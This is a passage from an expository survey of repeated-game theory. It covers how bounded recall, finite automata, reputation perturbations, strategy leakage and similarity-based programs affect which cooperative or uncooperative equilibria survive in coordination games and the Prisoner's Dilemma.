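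If an equilibrium starts well and turns bad later, the same argument applies from the first bad round. Whichever player was supposed to play B in that round plays A instead and keeps playing A. In common-interest games with unequal payoffs, a player can average close to the maximum only if the pair z occurs in nearly every round, so the other player does well too.

### What a grudge does

Aumann and Sorin first conjectured that limiting the complexity of the fixed rules would be enough, for example by requiring each rule to be a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of internal states). They found that the conjecture fails in a game with a third action that hurts both players.

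| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses C** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

An unforgiving rule can be added to the three constant ones. It plays A until the other player plays A, then plays C forever. A two-state automaton can carry it out.

Suppose both rational players always play B, getting 2 each per round, and Player 1 switches to A in the hope of reaching 3 each. Player 2 then concludes that Player 1 is following either the always-A rule or the unforgiving one. If Player 2 keeps playing B, the two rules look the same and Player 2 gets 1 per round. Switching to A gives Player 2 3 per round against the always-A rule, but against the unforgiving rule it gives 3 once and then nothing. In a long game, Player 2 will therefore keep playing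 B if the unforgiving rule is more than twice as likely as always-A. Player 1 would then get 1 per round instead of 2, so Player 1 doesn't switch. Both players stay at 2, although neither is unforgiving and both would prefer 3.

So the theorem allows a rule that depends on the last million rounds, but not one that depends on even a single fact for ever. The problem is that an experiment could then lower a player's payoff permanently. The unforgiving rule would be harmless in the coordination game, since a player who sticks to B against a partner who plays A already gets 0 and cannot get less.

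Aumann and Sorin's definition lets a rule respond only to the other player's moves. The theorem fails if rules can also depend on a player's own moves, even if they look back only one round, because players can then use their own moves to remember a grudge. For example, a player following the rule "play C if the other player just played A, or if I just played C" will play C forever after the other player plays A once, since each C leads to the next.

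It also fails with three players, because two of them can prolong a punishment by reacting to each other's moves. Suppose Players 2 and 3 each follow the rule "play C if Player 1 just played A or the other punisher just played C". If Player 1 plays A once, both play C in the next round, and each plays C in every later round because the other just did.

Aumann and Sorin compare their theorem with one by Fudenberg and Levine (1989), which needs no limit on recall because the player who has to experiment plays only once. In the 1989 theorem, a long-lived player meets a succession of partners who each play a single round. Those partners can safely respond to what the long-lived player seems to be doing, because any later punishment would fall on someone else.

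### Too few rules, and players who randomise

The imitation argument works only if one of the fixed rules is worth imitating. If the only fixed rule in the coordination game is "always B", two rational players who always play B are still in equilibrium. A sudden A doesn't match any rule that Player 2 considers possible, so Player 2 need not answer it with A. The theorem therefore requires some weight on every constant rule. In effect, a player may know that the other's possible rules have short memories, but must not rule out any constant action.

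The doubt also needs to be mutual. *Reputation and Perfection in Repeated Common Interest Games* (Thomas and Cripps, 1997) studies equally patient players when only one of them might be a fixed type that always plays the best action. It shows that in some equilibria that player gets close to the minmax payoff, even when perfection is imposed and discounting becomes negligible.

The theorem also fails when players randomise, but for a different reason. The imitation argument works because a surprising move shows that the player is following a fixed rule, but when a rational player randomises, fewer moves are surprising. In Aumann and Sorin's example, each player gets 1 if both choose A and 0 otherwise. In the first round, each player picks A or B with probability close to one half. If they choose the same action, both play A from then on. If only Player 1 chooses A, Player 1 continues with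 A, but Player 2 plays B until halfway through the game and then switches to A. If Player 2 switches early, a rational Player 1 punishes by playing B to the end. When only Player 2 chooses A, the roles are reversed.

Player 2 would like to join in at once, and could safely do so if Player 1 were following the always-A rule. But a rational Player 1 also opens with A about half the time, so an opening A is only weak evidence of a fixed rule, and Player 2 waits. In half of all cases the players waste half the game, so they average about 3/4 instead of 1. Similar constructions give every average from 0 to 1. Aumann and Sorin report that such counterexamples "are the rule rather than the exception", so the restriction to pure strategies is a serious limitation.

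### Programs that signal

In *Cooperation and Effective Computability*, Anderlini and Sabourian (1995) obtain a similar guarantee without limiting recall. They consider two-player common-interest games without discounting and require every strategy to be computable, meaning that some program could carry it out given unlimited time and memory. The fixed rules are programs too, and another program must be able to list them with their probabilities. If the list is rich enough, only the best payoffs remain as ε goes to 0.

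A player in this model convinces the other that it will cooperate by ruling out, one per round, the uncooperative programs it might be running. In the first round, its signalling program simulates the first uncooperative program on the list and takes a different action. In the next round it does the same with the second, and so on. Once the uncooperative programs not yet ruled out are together much less likely than the signalling program, it plays the cooperative action forever, and the other player's best reply is to cooperate too. For example, if the signalling program has a one-in-a-million share of the fixed rules, it keeps ruling out programs until the remaining uncooperative ones have a combined share of about one in a hundred million.

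The program must calculate its own probability to determine when to stop, and that probability depends on its own text. A theorem from computability theory makes this possible through the same kind of self-reference that lets a program reconstruct its own text.

*Cooperation and Computability in N-Player Games* (Anderlini and Sabourian, 1997) extends the method to any finite number of players, who take turns to signal. Once everyone else has given a convincing signal, the last player does best to cooperate. The second-to-last player can foresee this, so has a reason to signal, and the same reasoning works back to the first player. With infinitely many players, there is no last player to start from, and the result fails.

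### Nice rules, nasty twins and severe rules

*Cooperation and Punishment* (Evans and Thomas, 2000) proves that the mere possibility of friendly rules doesn't guarantee cooperation, because the players may also consider other rules possible. Suppose the players are stuck on a bad path. Every friendly rule has a nasty twin that behaves identically as long as the partner keeps to that path, but holds the partner to the minmax forever after the first departure. Players can't tell a rule from its twin while they stay on the path, and if the twins are much more likely than the originals, nobody will risk leaving it. For example, Aumann and Sorin's unforgiving rule is the twin of "always A" for a partner who is stuck at B.

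Bounded recall works because it excludes the twins. Requiring rules to be computable doesn't exclude them, since a small change to a program for a friendly rule produces its twin. Evans and Thomas trace Anderlini and Sabourian's result to another assumption, that each fixed program either chooses an action after every history or never chooses one. Some of the programs on which the result relies run forever without choosing an action. A twin of such a program would choose nothing on the bad path but would choose a punishment after a departure from it, which the assumption rules out. Evans and Thomas argue that a player who can imagine a program should also be free to imagine a slightly modified version of it.

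They then show that one severe rule can do what friendly rules can't. It plays the cooperative action until the partner doesn't, punishes for long enough to bring the partner's average payoff close to the floor, and then offers cooperation again. In the three-action game, it punishes a failure in round 10 with 291 rounds of C, and a failure in round 100 with 29,901.

A partner who never gives in to this rule ends up with an average payoff of 0. After enough punishment, the partner expects almost nothing from continuing to resist. The other player may really be following the severe rule, in which case cooperating from now on would yield 3 per round. If the other player is following an unforgiving rule instead, the partner loses very little by cooperating. So the partner cooperates, and a rational player can bring this about by imitating the severe rule.

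If this rule has any positive probability, the payoffs in every Nash equilibrium approach those of the best outcome as ε goes to 0. This holds whatever other rules are possible, and even when players randomise. In some games, such as the coordination game, an opponent can hold a player to a lower payoff by randomising than by playing predictably. In those games, the rule has to randomise its punishments.

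This guarantee covers more equilibria than Aumann and Sorin's, but it applies only to players who don't discount the future at all. An impatient player would lose too much by imitating punishments that grow without limit. Evans and Thomas say that their construction fails when both players discount equally, and they leave open whether another would work.

The severe rule has a long memory, so forgetting is not essential to the guarantee. But as with rules of bounded recall, a partner who has behaved badly can always return to cooperation. Watson (1996), who extended Aumann and Sorin's argument to more general games without discounting, also stresses that the fixed rules must be forgiving. Limited recall ensures this automatically, because a rule can't punish a partner for moves it no longer remembers.

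### Conflicting interests and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Aumann and Sorin's theorem doesn't apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it is not a common-interest game. The proof fails at the step where Player 2 works out that Player 1 always plays the cooperative action. Player 2's best reply in the coordination game is to do the same, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it is to defect and get 3 instead of 2. Player 1 then gets −1 for imitating an unconditional cooperator.

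The conclusion fails along with the proof if the only fixed rules are "always cooperate" and "always defect". Defecting is the best reply to both rules, and also to a rational partner who always defects, so permanent defection is a pure equilibrium however long the game lasts.

Allowing more rules creates a different problem, which Aumann and Sorin illustrate with a game known as the battle of the sexes.

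| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Let every rule with recall 0 or 1 be possible. The two payoffs add up to at most 3, so in any proposed equilibrium at least one player averages less than 2. Suppose it is Player 2. Player 2 can imitate a fixed rule by opening with an unexpected move and then playing B in every round. After a bounded loss, Player 1 learns that Player 2 won't switch, and gives in. Player 2 then averages close to 2, so the proposed strategies weren't an equilibrium. The same argument rules out every proposed pure equilibrium, so the game has none, and the claim that all its pure equilibria are efficient is only vacuously true.

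Aumann and Sorin conjecture, "with some trepidation", that for a suitable range of fixed rules, a game has no pure equilibrium if it lacks an outcome that is at least as good for both players as every other. The Prisoner's Dilemma is such a game. If they are right, bounded recall would remove permanent defection as an equilibrium of that game, but it would also remove every other pure equilibrium.

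The 1982 theorem guarantees cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it assumes that the added type plays tit-for-tat. *Inefficient Stage Nash is not Stable* (Norman, 2018) considers all possible perturbations instead of choosing a type. Roughly, a set of equilibria is strategically stable if every sufficiently small perturbation of the game has an equilibrium close to the set, and no smaller set has this property. Permanent defection is not stable when players are very patient. A player who cares only about long-run averages loses nothing by trying cooperation for a while and returning to defection if the partner doesn't reciprocate. Under some perturbations the partner reciprocates with a small probability, which makes the attempt worthwhile. Grim is not stable either, because a single slip leads to permanent defection.

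Norman finds a stable set among strategies that resemble "perfect tit-for-tat", in which a player cooperates if both players made the same choice in the previous round and defects otherwise. If one player defects alone, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. The results are strongest for players who care only about long-run average payoffs, and weaker for players who discount future payoffs. The results rule out permanent mutual defection, but they don't address a cycle that favors one player and that the players enforce with temporary punishments.

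## When does limited memory leave the folk theorem standing?

In Aumann and Sorin's theorem, the rational players remember everything and only the fixed rules have limited memory. A more direct way to remove bad equilibria would be to limit the players themselves. Some limit is realistic, since Neyman points out in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that the number of strategies in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma has more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. Restricting players to simple strategies might prevent them from carrying out the threats that sustain bad equilibria, but most of those threats need little memory, and permanent defection needs none.

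### States and recall

Game theorists usually limit either how many rounds a strategy can recall or how many states the finite automaton playing it can have. The automaton plays a set action in each state, and the other player's move determines which state comes next.

An automaton can store a fact forever. Grim needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting, with no way back from the second to the first. A player who sees only a fixed number of the other player's recent moves can't play Grim, because an older defection would be out of view. An automaton can carry out any bounded-recall strategy that doesn't use the round number, though it may need many states. A strategy that depends on the other player's last ten moves can need 2,047 states, one for each sequence of up to ten moves.

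The difference is smaller if players also recall their own moves, because they can use those moves to keep track of an earlier defection. For example, both players could cooperate if both cooperated in the last round and defect otherwise. After a single defection, both then defect forever. This rule requires recalling only one round, but it punishes a lone defector exactly as Grim does and, like Grim, is subgame perfect for discount factors of at least 1/3.

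### Finite automata

*Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games* (Kalai and Stanford, 1988) measures a strategy's complexity by the number of different strategies it can turn into as the game goes on. Grim can stay as it is or turn into permanent defection, so its complexity is 2. This number always equals the number of states in the smallest automaton that plays the strategy.

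Strategies of finite complexity can approximate the payoffs of every subgame-perfect equilibrium. These strategies form an ε-equilibrium, which means that after any history, no player can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating.

A rounding argument shows why it is plausible that finitely many states are enough. An equilibrium may treat infinitely many histories differently, but the players' incentives after each history depend on the list of payoffs they can expect from then on. These lists all lie in a bounded region, which can be divided into finitely many small cells, with one state for each cell. Replacing one list with another from the same cell causes a small error in every round, and discounting keeps the total error small.

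Many equilibria need no approximation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the lopsided cycle that gives Player 1 about 2.5 and Player 2 about 0.5 takes three states, two for the cycle and one for the punishment. The schedule with one cooperative round in twenty takes 21 states. A cap of 20 states would rule out that schedule but still allow permanent defection, which takes one state and is worse for both players. In the coordination game, always choosing B also takes one state.

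Kalai and Stanford also find that in most two-player games, the two strategies in a subgame-perfect equilibrium are equally complex if the equilibrium survives small changes in the discount factor.

### Writing the history into recent moves

Bounded recall is a tighter restriction, because players can retain old information only by repeatedly encoding it in their moves. *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring* (Mailath and Olszewski, 2008) studies strategies that depend on everyone's actions in the last L rounds and sometimes also on the round number. Its equilibria hold even against a deviator with unlimited memory.

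The lopsided cycle shows how limited memory can let a player deviate unpunished. Suppose the players recall only the last round and don't know the round number. If Player 1 alone defected in the last round, the cycle requires both to cooperate now. But if Player 1 defects in every round, Player 2 only ever remembers one defection, which the cycle allows. Player 2 therefore keeps cooperating, and Player 1 gets 3 every time.

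With a recall of two rounds, the following rules work. Both players cooperate in the first round, and then:

- If both cooperated in the last round, Player 1 defects and Player 2 cooperates.
- If Player 1 alone defected in the last round and both cooperated in the round before, both cooperate.
- In every other case, both defect.

If Player 1 now defects twice in a row, both players defect from then on. Only a round of mutual cooperation would end the punishment, so neither player can end it alone. These strategies are subgame perfect when δ is at least about 0.77, the same threshold as with full memory.

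The one-in-twenty schedule requires players to recall 20 rounds. They cooperate in the first round, and after that only if the last 20 rounds consist of one round of mutual cooperation followed by 19 of mutual defection. If they recall 18 rounds or fewer and don't know the round number, they can't even follow the schedule, because rounds 20 and 21 look the same to them.

Mailath and Olszewski describe a harder case, in which the players take turns cooperating alone and so average 1 each. Suppose they remember three rounds, and the punishment for skipping a turn is two further rounds of mutual defection. Player 1 skips a turn, then cooperates one round late. If Player 2 cooperates alone in the next round, the last three rounds look just as they would shortly after a completed punishment, and the cycle resumes. A patient Player 2 prefers resuming the cycle to continuing the punishment. Player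 1 can therefore cut the punishment short, so the threat of it doesn't deter Player 1 from skipping.

One solution is to set aside every T-th round for an announcement. In that round, all the players choose a prearranged combination of actions if nobody has deviated since the last announcement, and their punishment actions otherwise. They never have to remember anything older than the last announcement. The combination must differ from the punishment actions for at least two players, so that a deviator can't single-handedly announce that nobody has deviated. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation meets this requirement.

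When the punishment depends on who deviated, the players need more than one round to announce which situation they are in. With n players, Mailath and Olszewski use 2n + 1 rounds, one for each possible situation: the original path, the punishment of each player, and the phase that follows each punishment. With four players, that makes nine rounds, in which the players use one action for "yes" and another for "no". The announcement doesn't include how much of a punishment remains, so a punishment in progress starts again, and one that should last ten rounds can last up to 19.

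The results built on this idea differ in their conditions:

- Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2009) need only one round of recall to prove the subgame-perfect folk theorem, but they require a rich set of actions. Two shops, for instance, could use the last few decimal places of their prices to record how many rounds of a price war remain.
- With finitely many actions and two players, a fixed recall is enough to get as close as one likes to any feasible payoffs strictly above the minmax, where the punisher may not randomise. The players don't need the round number. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian proved this first, in work that appeared in 2016 as *Bounded memory Folk Theorem*, and Mailath and Olszewski give a simpler proof.
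- With three or more players, Mailath and Olszewski's general theorem lets the strategies depend on the round number.

Both of Mailath and Olszewski's general theorems require the dimension condition, even for two players, so they don't cover the coordination game. For each target, the same strategies work at every discount factor close enough to 1, whereas an earlier theorem by Hörner and Olszewski required longer recall as the players became more patient.

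Forgetting can even make an equilibrium more robust. Suppose each player sees the others' actions with occasional small errors, and the players nearly always see the same thing. With unlimited memory, a single disagreement can permanently disrupt the players' coordination. With recall bounded at L rounds, they agree again once the error is more than L rounds old. Mailath and Olszewski use this to show that their equilibria, both good and bad, survive such errors. The argument wouldn't work if each player's errors were independent of the others'.

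### When players prefer simpler machines

A memory limit leaves players free to use all the memory it allows. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein 1986) and *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Abreu and Rubinstein 1988), players instead value simplicity for its own sake. Each player chooses an automaton once, before play begins, and prefers the one with fewer states when two earn the same payoff. Payoff still comes first, so a player would accept any number of extra states for even a slightly higher payoff.

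Even with this slight preference, two players both using Grim is no longer an equilibrium. When they meet, neither ever uses the state for defecting, so each could drop it and always cooperate, with the same payoff and one state fewer. But if one player drops it, the other can defect without being punished.

Cooperation is still possible if the players use their punishment state at least once. Suppose each automaton starts by defecting, switches to cooperation once the other player has defected, and returns to its first state if the other defects again. Two such automata defect in the first round and cooperate in every later round. A player who defects after the first round gains 1 and loses 2 in the next round, so neither player gains by deviating if δ is above 1/2. Neither player can drop a state, because the other automaton would keep defecting against one that always cooperates.

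In his 1986 paper, Rubinstein also requires each automaton to remain the best choice at every stage of the game. After the opening round, the state for defecting is again idle, so a player would drop it. He shows that mutual cooperation then can't be the outcome. The players can only defect permanently or take turns cooperating alone, and taking turns gives them at most 1 each if they share equally.

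Rubinstein and Abreu work out which payoffs remain in the less demanding version, where players can't change automata during play. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2014) summarises the argument, which has two main steps.

1. A player who faces an automaton with m states never needs more than m. The best action depends only on which state the other automaton is in, and m states are enough to keep track of that. In equilibrium, therefore, both automata have the same number of states.
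2. If a player takes the same action in two rounds of the cycle while the other takes different actions, the first player can merge two states into one and let the other's move determine what comes next. That saves a state, so in equilibrium it can't be possible. Each action of one player must always go with the same action of the other.

The lopsided cycle fails at the second step. Player 2 cooperates in every round, so it needs two states only to check whether Player 1 cooperates on schedule. Player 2 would merge the two states, and Player 1 could then defect in every round.

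In the Prisoner's Dilemma, equilibrium play can therefore combine mutual cooperation with mutual defection, or alternate between the two outcomes in which only one player cooperates, but it can't mix these two patterns. This reduces the folk theorem's four-sided region to two line segments, one from (0, 0) to (2, 2) and one from (2, 0) to (0, 2), which cross at (1, 1).

The point (0, 0) remains because permanent defection takes only one state, the fewest an automaton can have. A payoff of 0.1 each also remains, as does a division close to (2, 0). A preference for simplicity removes most of the region but does not raise its worst point. In the coordination game, always choosing B survives because it also takes only one state.

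A stronger preference for simplicity hurts cooperation. In Banks and Sundaram (1990), players also care, after payoffs and the number of states, about the number of transitions between states. An automaton needs more transitions to monitor the other player more closely. The only equilibria that remain are sequences of stage-game equilibria, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players always defect.

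The reduction to two segments also depends on the model. In Hernández and Solan's model, each state in a player's automaton lowers that player's payoff by a small amount, and players can choose their automata at random. As that amount goes to zero, every feasible payoff pair strictly above the minmax (again without randomised punishments) is possible once more, as long as the set of such pairs is two-dimensional.

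Their players open with a punishment phase, go through a long fixed sequence of moves, and then settle into the cycle they want, reusing some of the states from the long sequence. A reused state accepts more than one move from the other player, so a deviation there would go unpunished. But the other player doesn't know which states these are. A player with a large enough automaton could find and exploit them, but the charge for states makes that unprofitable.

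### Too few states to count to the end

When everyone knows which round is last, limited memory can create cooperative equilibria. Neyman first showed this in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), without assuming that players are irrational or doubt each other's rationality.

In a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma where each player is an automaton with at most 99 states, two Grim players get 200 each. The only profitable deviation is to cooperate for 99 rounds and then defect, which would earn 201. But against a partner that always cooperates, an automaton needs 100 states to do this, one for each round it has to count. With 99 states, it can first defect no later than round 99. It then gets 98 × 2 + 3 = 199 and nothing in the last round, so Grim is an equilibrium.

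Neyman's later paper, *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, covers larger automata and all two-player games. As the game gets longer, the equilibrium payoffs approach the whole set of feasible, individually rational payoffs, provided that at least one player's limit on states grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds. This holds even if the players have enough states to count the rounds. The result is a folk theorem, so equilibrium payoffs can approach those of the lopsided cycle as well as those of mutual cooperation. Permanent defection also remains an equilibrium, as it was with unlimited memory.

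### When forgetting destroys cooperation

Memory limits can also remove the good equilibria and keep the bad ones. In the line of strangers who each decide whether to help the person before them, nobody helped if people could see only recent actions and didn't randomise. Randomising restores cooperation, but precariously, because people are indifferent between helping and refusing. Suppose helping costs 1 and is worth 3 to the person helped. Everyone helps after seeing their predecessor help, and refuses with probability 1/3 after seeing a refusal. Refusing then saves 1 but brings a 1/3 chance of losing 3, which is an expected loss of 1, so nobody gains or loses by breaking the rule.

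Suppose instead that the cost varies slightly from person to person, and each person knows only their own. A person strictly prefers to help if their cost is 0.99 and to refuse if it is 1.01, whatever their predecessor did. Almost nobody is indifferent, so almost nobody reacts to what they saw. Helping then goes unrewarded, so everyone refuses.

Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013) show this kind of collapse in a broad class of games in which players move one at a time. If memory is finite and each player's payoffs are subject to small private shocks, then in every equilibrium that survives, players ignore any part of the history that doesn't affect payoffs. The result depends on players moving one at a time, because the next player then never sees the oldest action that the current player sees, as in the line of helpers. In the simultaneous Prisoner's Dilemma, both players see the same last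 round and respond to it together, and each has a strict reason to defect when expecting the other to, which small payoff shocks don't remove.

Noisy observation can cause a similar failure even when players move simultaneously. Mailath and Olszewski cite a result by Cole and Kocherlakota (2005) on a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players see only an imperfect public signal of each other's actions. Cole and Kocherlakota consider equilibria in which both players always act alike. Permanent defection is always such an equilibrium, and in some versions of the game its payoff is the only one possible with bounded recall. With unlimited memory, these versions have other equilibria too.

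### When one player remembers more

Unequal memory matters mainly because it changes the players' minmax payoffs. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1993) shows that a moderate memory advantage barely helps in the long run in two-player zero-sum games. Even if one player has the square or the cube of the other's number of states, the value of the game approaches its one-shot value as both automata grow, because the weaker player can repeat a long random sequence of moves that the stronger player can't predict.

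A player with exponentially more memory states than its opponent can learn the opponent's sequence of moves and respond to each move as if seeing it in advance. Neyman gives a bound for when this happens. With two actions, the stronger player's number of states must grow faster than 2^n, where n is the weaker player's number of states.

In the coordination game, a player who can predict the other's moves can guarantee at least 1 by matching them, up from the 2/3 that either player can guarantee against unpredictable play. The weaker player's guaranteed payoff falls to 0, because the stronger player could mismatch every move. But the two players always get the same payoff, so in equilibrium neither gets less than the stronger player can guarantee, and the worst equilibrium payoff rises from 2/3 to about 1. Prediction changes nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player can already guarantee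 0 by always defecting and can get no more than that against an opponent who always defects.

With three players, two can combine against the third. Bavly and Peretz (2019), in *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*, use a game in which Player 3 loses 1 if all three players choose the same one of two actions, and nothing otherwise. If Players 1 and 2 each choose by tossing their own coin, Player 3 loses 1/4 on average. If they could both follow one coin toss hidden from Player 3, they would always match each other, and Player 3 would lose 1/2 on average.

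With full memory they can't do this, because Player 3 sees everything they could use to coordinate. With bounded recall, two players who each remember k rounds can play a coordinated sequence that repeats only after about 2k rounds. A third player who remembers fewer rounds than the sequence lasts sees part of it but can't tell what comes next, unless they use their own moves to record what they saw earlier. Players can therefore push an opponent below the usual minmax even if they all remember the same number of rounds.

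Bavly and Peretz show that if Player 3 remembers m rounds and the others remember at most k, Player 3's floor drops below the usual one by at most a constant times √(k/m), plus an error that vanishes as the memories grow. The drop therefore vanishes if m grows faster than any fixed multiple of k, but a memory ten or a hundred times as long as k may not be enough in every game. If m grows exponentially with k, Player 3 can predict the others and loses almost nothing. The equilibrium payoffs still include nearly all feasible payoffs above the new floors.

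In *Cooperation in Games with Forgetfulness*, Thomadsen and Bhardwaj study managers and firms that may forget what happened, and find that forgetting can either hinder or help cooperation. It weakens punishment, because players can't punish a deviation they don't remember. But under some conditions it also makes deviating less effective and makes very severe punishments credible, including some that push a player below the stage-game minmax. Forgetful players can then sustain cooperation where players with perfect memory couldn't.

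### When a longer memory gives no advantage

Players with limited memory might be in equilibrium only because none of them remembers enough to deviate profitably. *Payoff equivalence and complete strategy spaces of direct reciprocity* (LaPorte, Hilbe and colleagues, 2026) identifies when this can't happen. It considers strategies that depend on some function of the history, such as the outcome of the last round or the number of players who cooperated in it. The function must be recursive, meaning that its old value and the newest round together determine its new value.

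The outcome of the last round is recursive, but the number of times your partner cooperated in the last two rounds is not. If that number was one and your partner has just cooperated, the new number could be one or two, depending on whether your partner cooperated in the round that dropped out of view. Only 78,721 of the about ten billion ways to group the possible two-round histories are recursive, but you can always make a grouping recursive by dividing it more finely.

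Levínský and co-authors proved that if your opponent's strategy depends on a recursive function of the history, you have a best reply that depends on the same function, and it stays a best reply after every history. LaPorte and colleagues later proved that if the function looks back a fixed number of rounds, then for any strategy you use, best reply or not, some strategy based on the same function gives each player exactly the same payoff as your original strategy does.

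If both players respond only to the outcome of the last round and neither can gain with another strategy of that kind, a player with a perfect memory can't gain either. Restricting everyone to such strategies can remove equilibria from a discounted game, but it can't create any. This is consistent with Neyman's result because the profitable deviation there requires counting rounds up to a known end.

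The kind of information can matter more than the amount. LaPorte and colleagues give an example with the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used here, for players who care about long-run averages. One player uses a strategy that always cooperates if the other player cooperated in both of the last two rounds, cooperates with probability 0.85 if the other cooperated in one of them, and never cooperates if the other defected in both. This strategy earns 2 against itself, and no strategy that responds only to the other player's last two moves earns more against it. But a player who alternates between cooperating and defecting has always cooperated in exactly one of the last two rounds. The other player therefore cooperates 85% of the time, and the alternating player averages 0.85 × 3 − 0.5 = 2.05. The alternating player needs to remember only their own last move.

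The table shows how each restriction affects the best and worst equilibria, where "best" means the highest equal payoff. The rows are for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with patient players unless another game is listed.

| Restriction | Best equilibrium | Worst equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automata with at least two states | 2 each, unchanged | 0 each, unchanged |
| Recall of at least one round, including one's own moves | 2 each, unchanged | 0 each, unchanged |
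| Preference for fewer states | 2 each on long-run average, after an opening defection | 0 each, unchanged |
| Preference for fewer states, with automata optimal at every stage | Falls to 1 each, by taking turns | 0 each, unchanged |
| Small charge per state, with randomly chosen automata | 2 each, unchanged | 0 each, unchanged |
| Known last round, with fewer states than rounds | Rises from 0 to 2 each | 0 each, unchanged |
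| Finite memory, moves one at a time and private payoff shocks (line of helpers) | Falls from everyone helping to nobody helping | Nobody helps, unchanged |
| Bounded recall, noisy public signals and players who always act alike | Falls to permanent defection in some versions | Permanent defection, unchanged |
| One automaton exponentially larger than the other (coordination game) | 2 each, unchanged | Rises from 2/3 to about 1 each |
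| Two players with bounded recall against a third (matching game) | Depends on the game | The third player's floor can fall from −1/4 to about −1/2 |

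## Does seeing only part of the source code give a better guarantee?

Players often have partial information about each other's strategies. A rival's plan may leak, or two firms may know that they bought the same pricing software. Programs that read each other completely can sustain nearly every outcome the folk theorem allows, good or bad. A small chance of a leak can remove the bad outcomes and keep the good ones, but a similarity score or a vague belief about the other's program can't, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

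### A strategy that may leak

In *Information leakage forces cooperation* (Matsui, 1989), each player chooses a strategy for the whole repeated game before play begins. With a small probability, one player's choice then leaks to the other, who may switch to a different strategy for a small reduction in payoff. If only one player's strategy can leak, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is Pareto efficient.

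The reason is that a player can hide an offer in a strategy, and the offer costs nothing if nobody sees it. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma plan to defect in every round, they care about long-run averages, and only Player 1's strategy can leak. Player 1 could replace permanent defection with this rule:

- Defect in round 1.
- If Player 2 cooperated in round 1, cooperate from round 2 on until Player 2 defects, and then defect forever.
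- If Player 2 defected in round 1, defect forever.

Without a leak, Player 2 defects as planned and Player 1 still gets 0. If the rule leaks, Player 2 can see that cooperating in every round brings an average of 2 instead of 0, and switches, so Player 1 also gets 2. With a 1% chance of a leak, the hidden offer raises Player 1's expected average from 0 to 0.02. Even this small gain means that permanent defection is not an equilibrium.

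The same trick works against any inefficient equilibrium in which the players don't randomise. Player 1 keeps the old strategy but adds a path that is better for both players and is available only after a move Player 2 would never make without a leak, so play stays the same if nothing leaks. The switching cost stops an informed Player 2 from switching between equally good replies when the leaked strategy is the expected one, but it has to be small enough that Player 2 still gains by taking the new path.

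Subgame perfection is essential here because it requires an informed Player 2 to choose a best reply to the strategy that leaked. In a Nash equilibrium, Player 2 could instead plan to answer any leaked offer with permanent defection, since that plan doesn't lower Player 2's payoff as long as Player 1 never makes an offer.

A one-sided leak therefore improves the worst equilibrium. In the coordination game, the only remaining equilibrium payoff is 2 each. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the leak rules out payoffs of 0 each and 0.1 each, but not the lopsided cycle, because no offer could make both players better off. The leak also protects Player 1 slightly, since Player 1 can defect unless an informed Player 2 accepts very harsh terms. This strategy can get Player 1 nearly 8/3 after a leak and at least 0 otherwise, or about 0.027 on average if the chance of a leak is 1%.

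This argument can fail when leaks go in both directions, because it holds only if Player 1 cannot change strategy after the leak. If a leak reveals both strategies at once and both players can then switch, each player's best choice depends on what they expect the other to switch to, so the game again has many equilibria.

For example, suppose an equilibrium gives each player 0.1, and Player 1 adds a hidden offer of full cooperation. The players may expect that, if this offer leaks, both will switch to a path that gives 0.05 to Player 1 and 2.65 to Player 2, with permanent defection if either departs from it. As long as switching lowers a player's payoff by less than 0.05, each player does best to switch if the other does. The offer would leave Player 1 worse off, so Player 1 doesn't make it, and the equilibrium with 0.1 each remains. Players in Safronov and Strulovici's model deter proposals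 in the same way.

### A single number for similarity

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues study programs that receive only one number, a measure of how different the two programs are. In their main example, each player chooses a threshold, and their program cooperates if the number it receives is at or below that threshold. The number is the distance between the two thresholds plus noise, drawn separately for each program and uniformly from 0 to 1.

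If both players choose a threshold of 1, both programs always cooperate. Suppose Player 1 lowers their threshold to 1 − x, where x is at most 1/2. Player 2's program now sees x plus noise, so it cooperates with probability 1 − x. Player 1's program sees the same distance but has a lower threshold, so it cooperates with probability 1 − 2x. With the payoffs used here, Player 1 gets

3(1 − x) − (1 − 2x) = 2 − x,

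which is less than 2. Player 1 can't defect more often without making the programs less alike, and Player 2's response costs more than the extra defection gains.

By the same reasoning, any common threshold θ between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium. Both programs then cooperate with probability θ, and each player gets 2θ. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if players don't randomise over thresholds, the only other equilibria in this example are those in which both programs always defect. Both players therefore get the same payoff in every equilibrium, but that payoff can be anything from 0 to 2. A threshold of 0.05 gives each player the familiar 0.1.

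More noise of this kind does no harm, because players can raise their thresholds in proportion. Noise without an upper limit rules out full cooperation, because no finite threshold makes cooperation certain and a program that always cooperates gives the other player a reason to defect. If the noise is normally distributed, and cooperating gives the other player only twice what the cooperator gives up instead of three times, then programs cooperate at most half the time in equilibrium.

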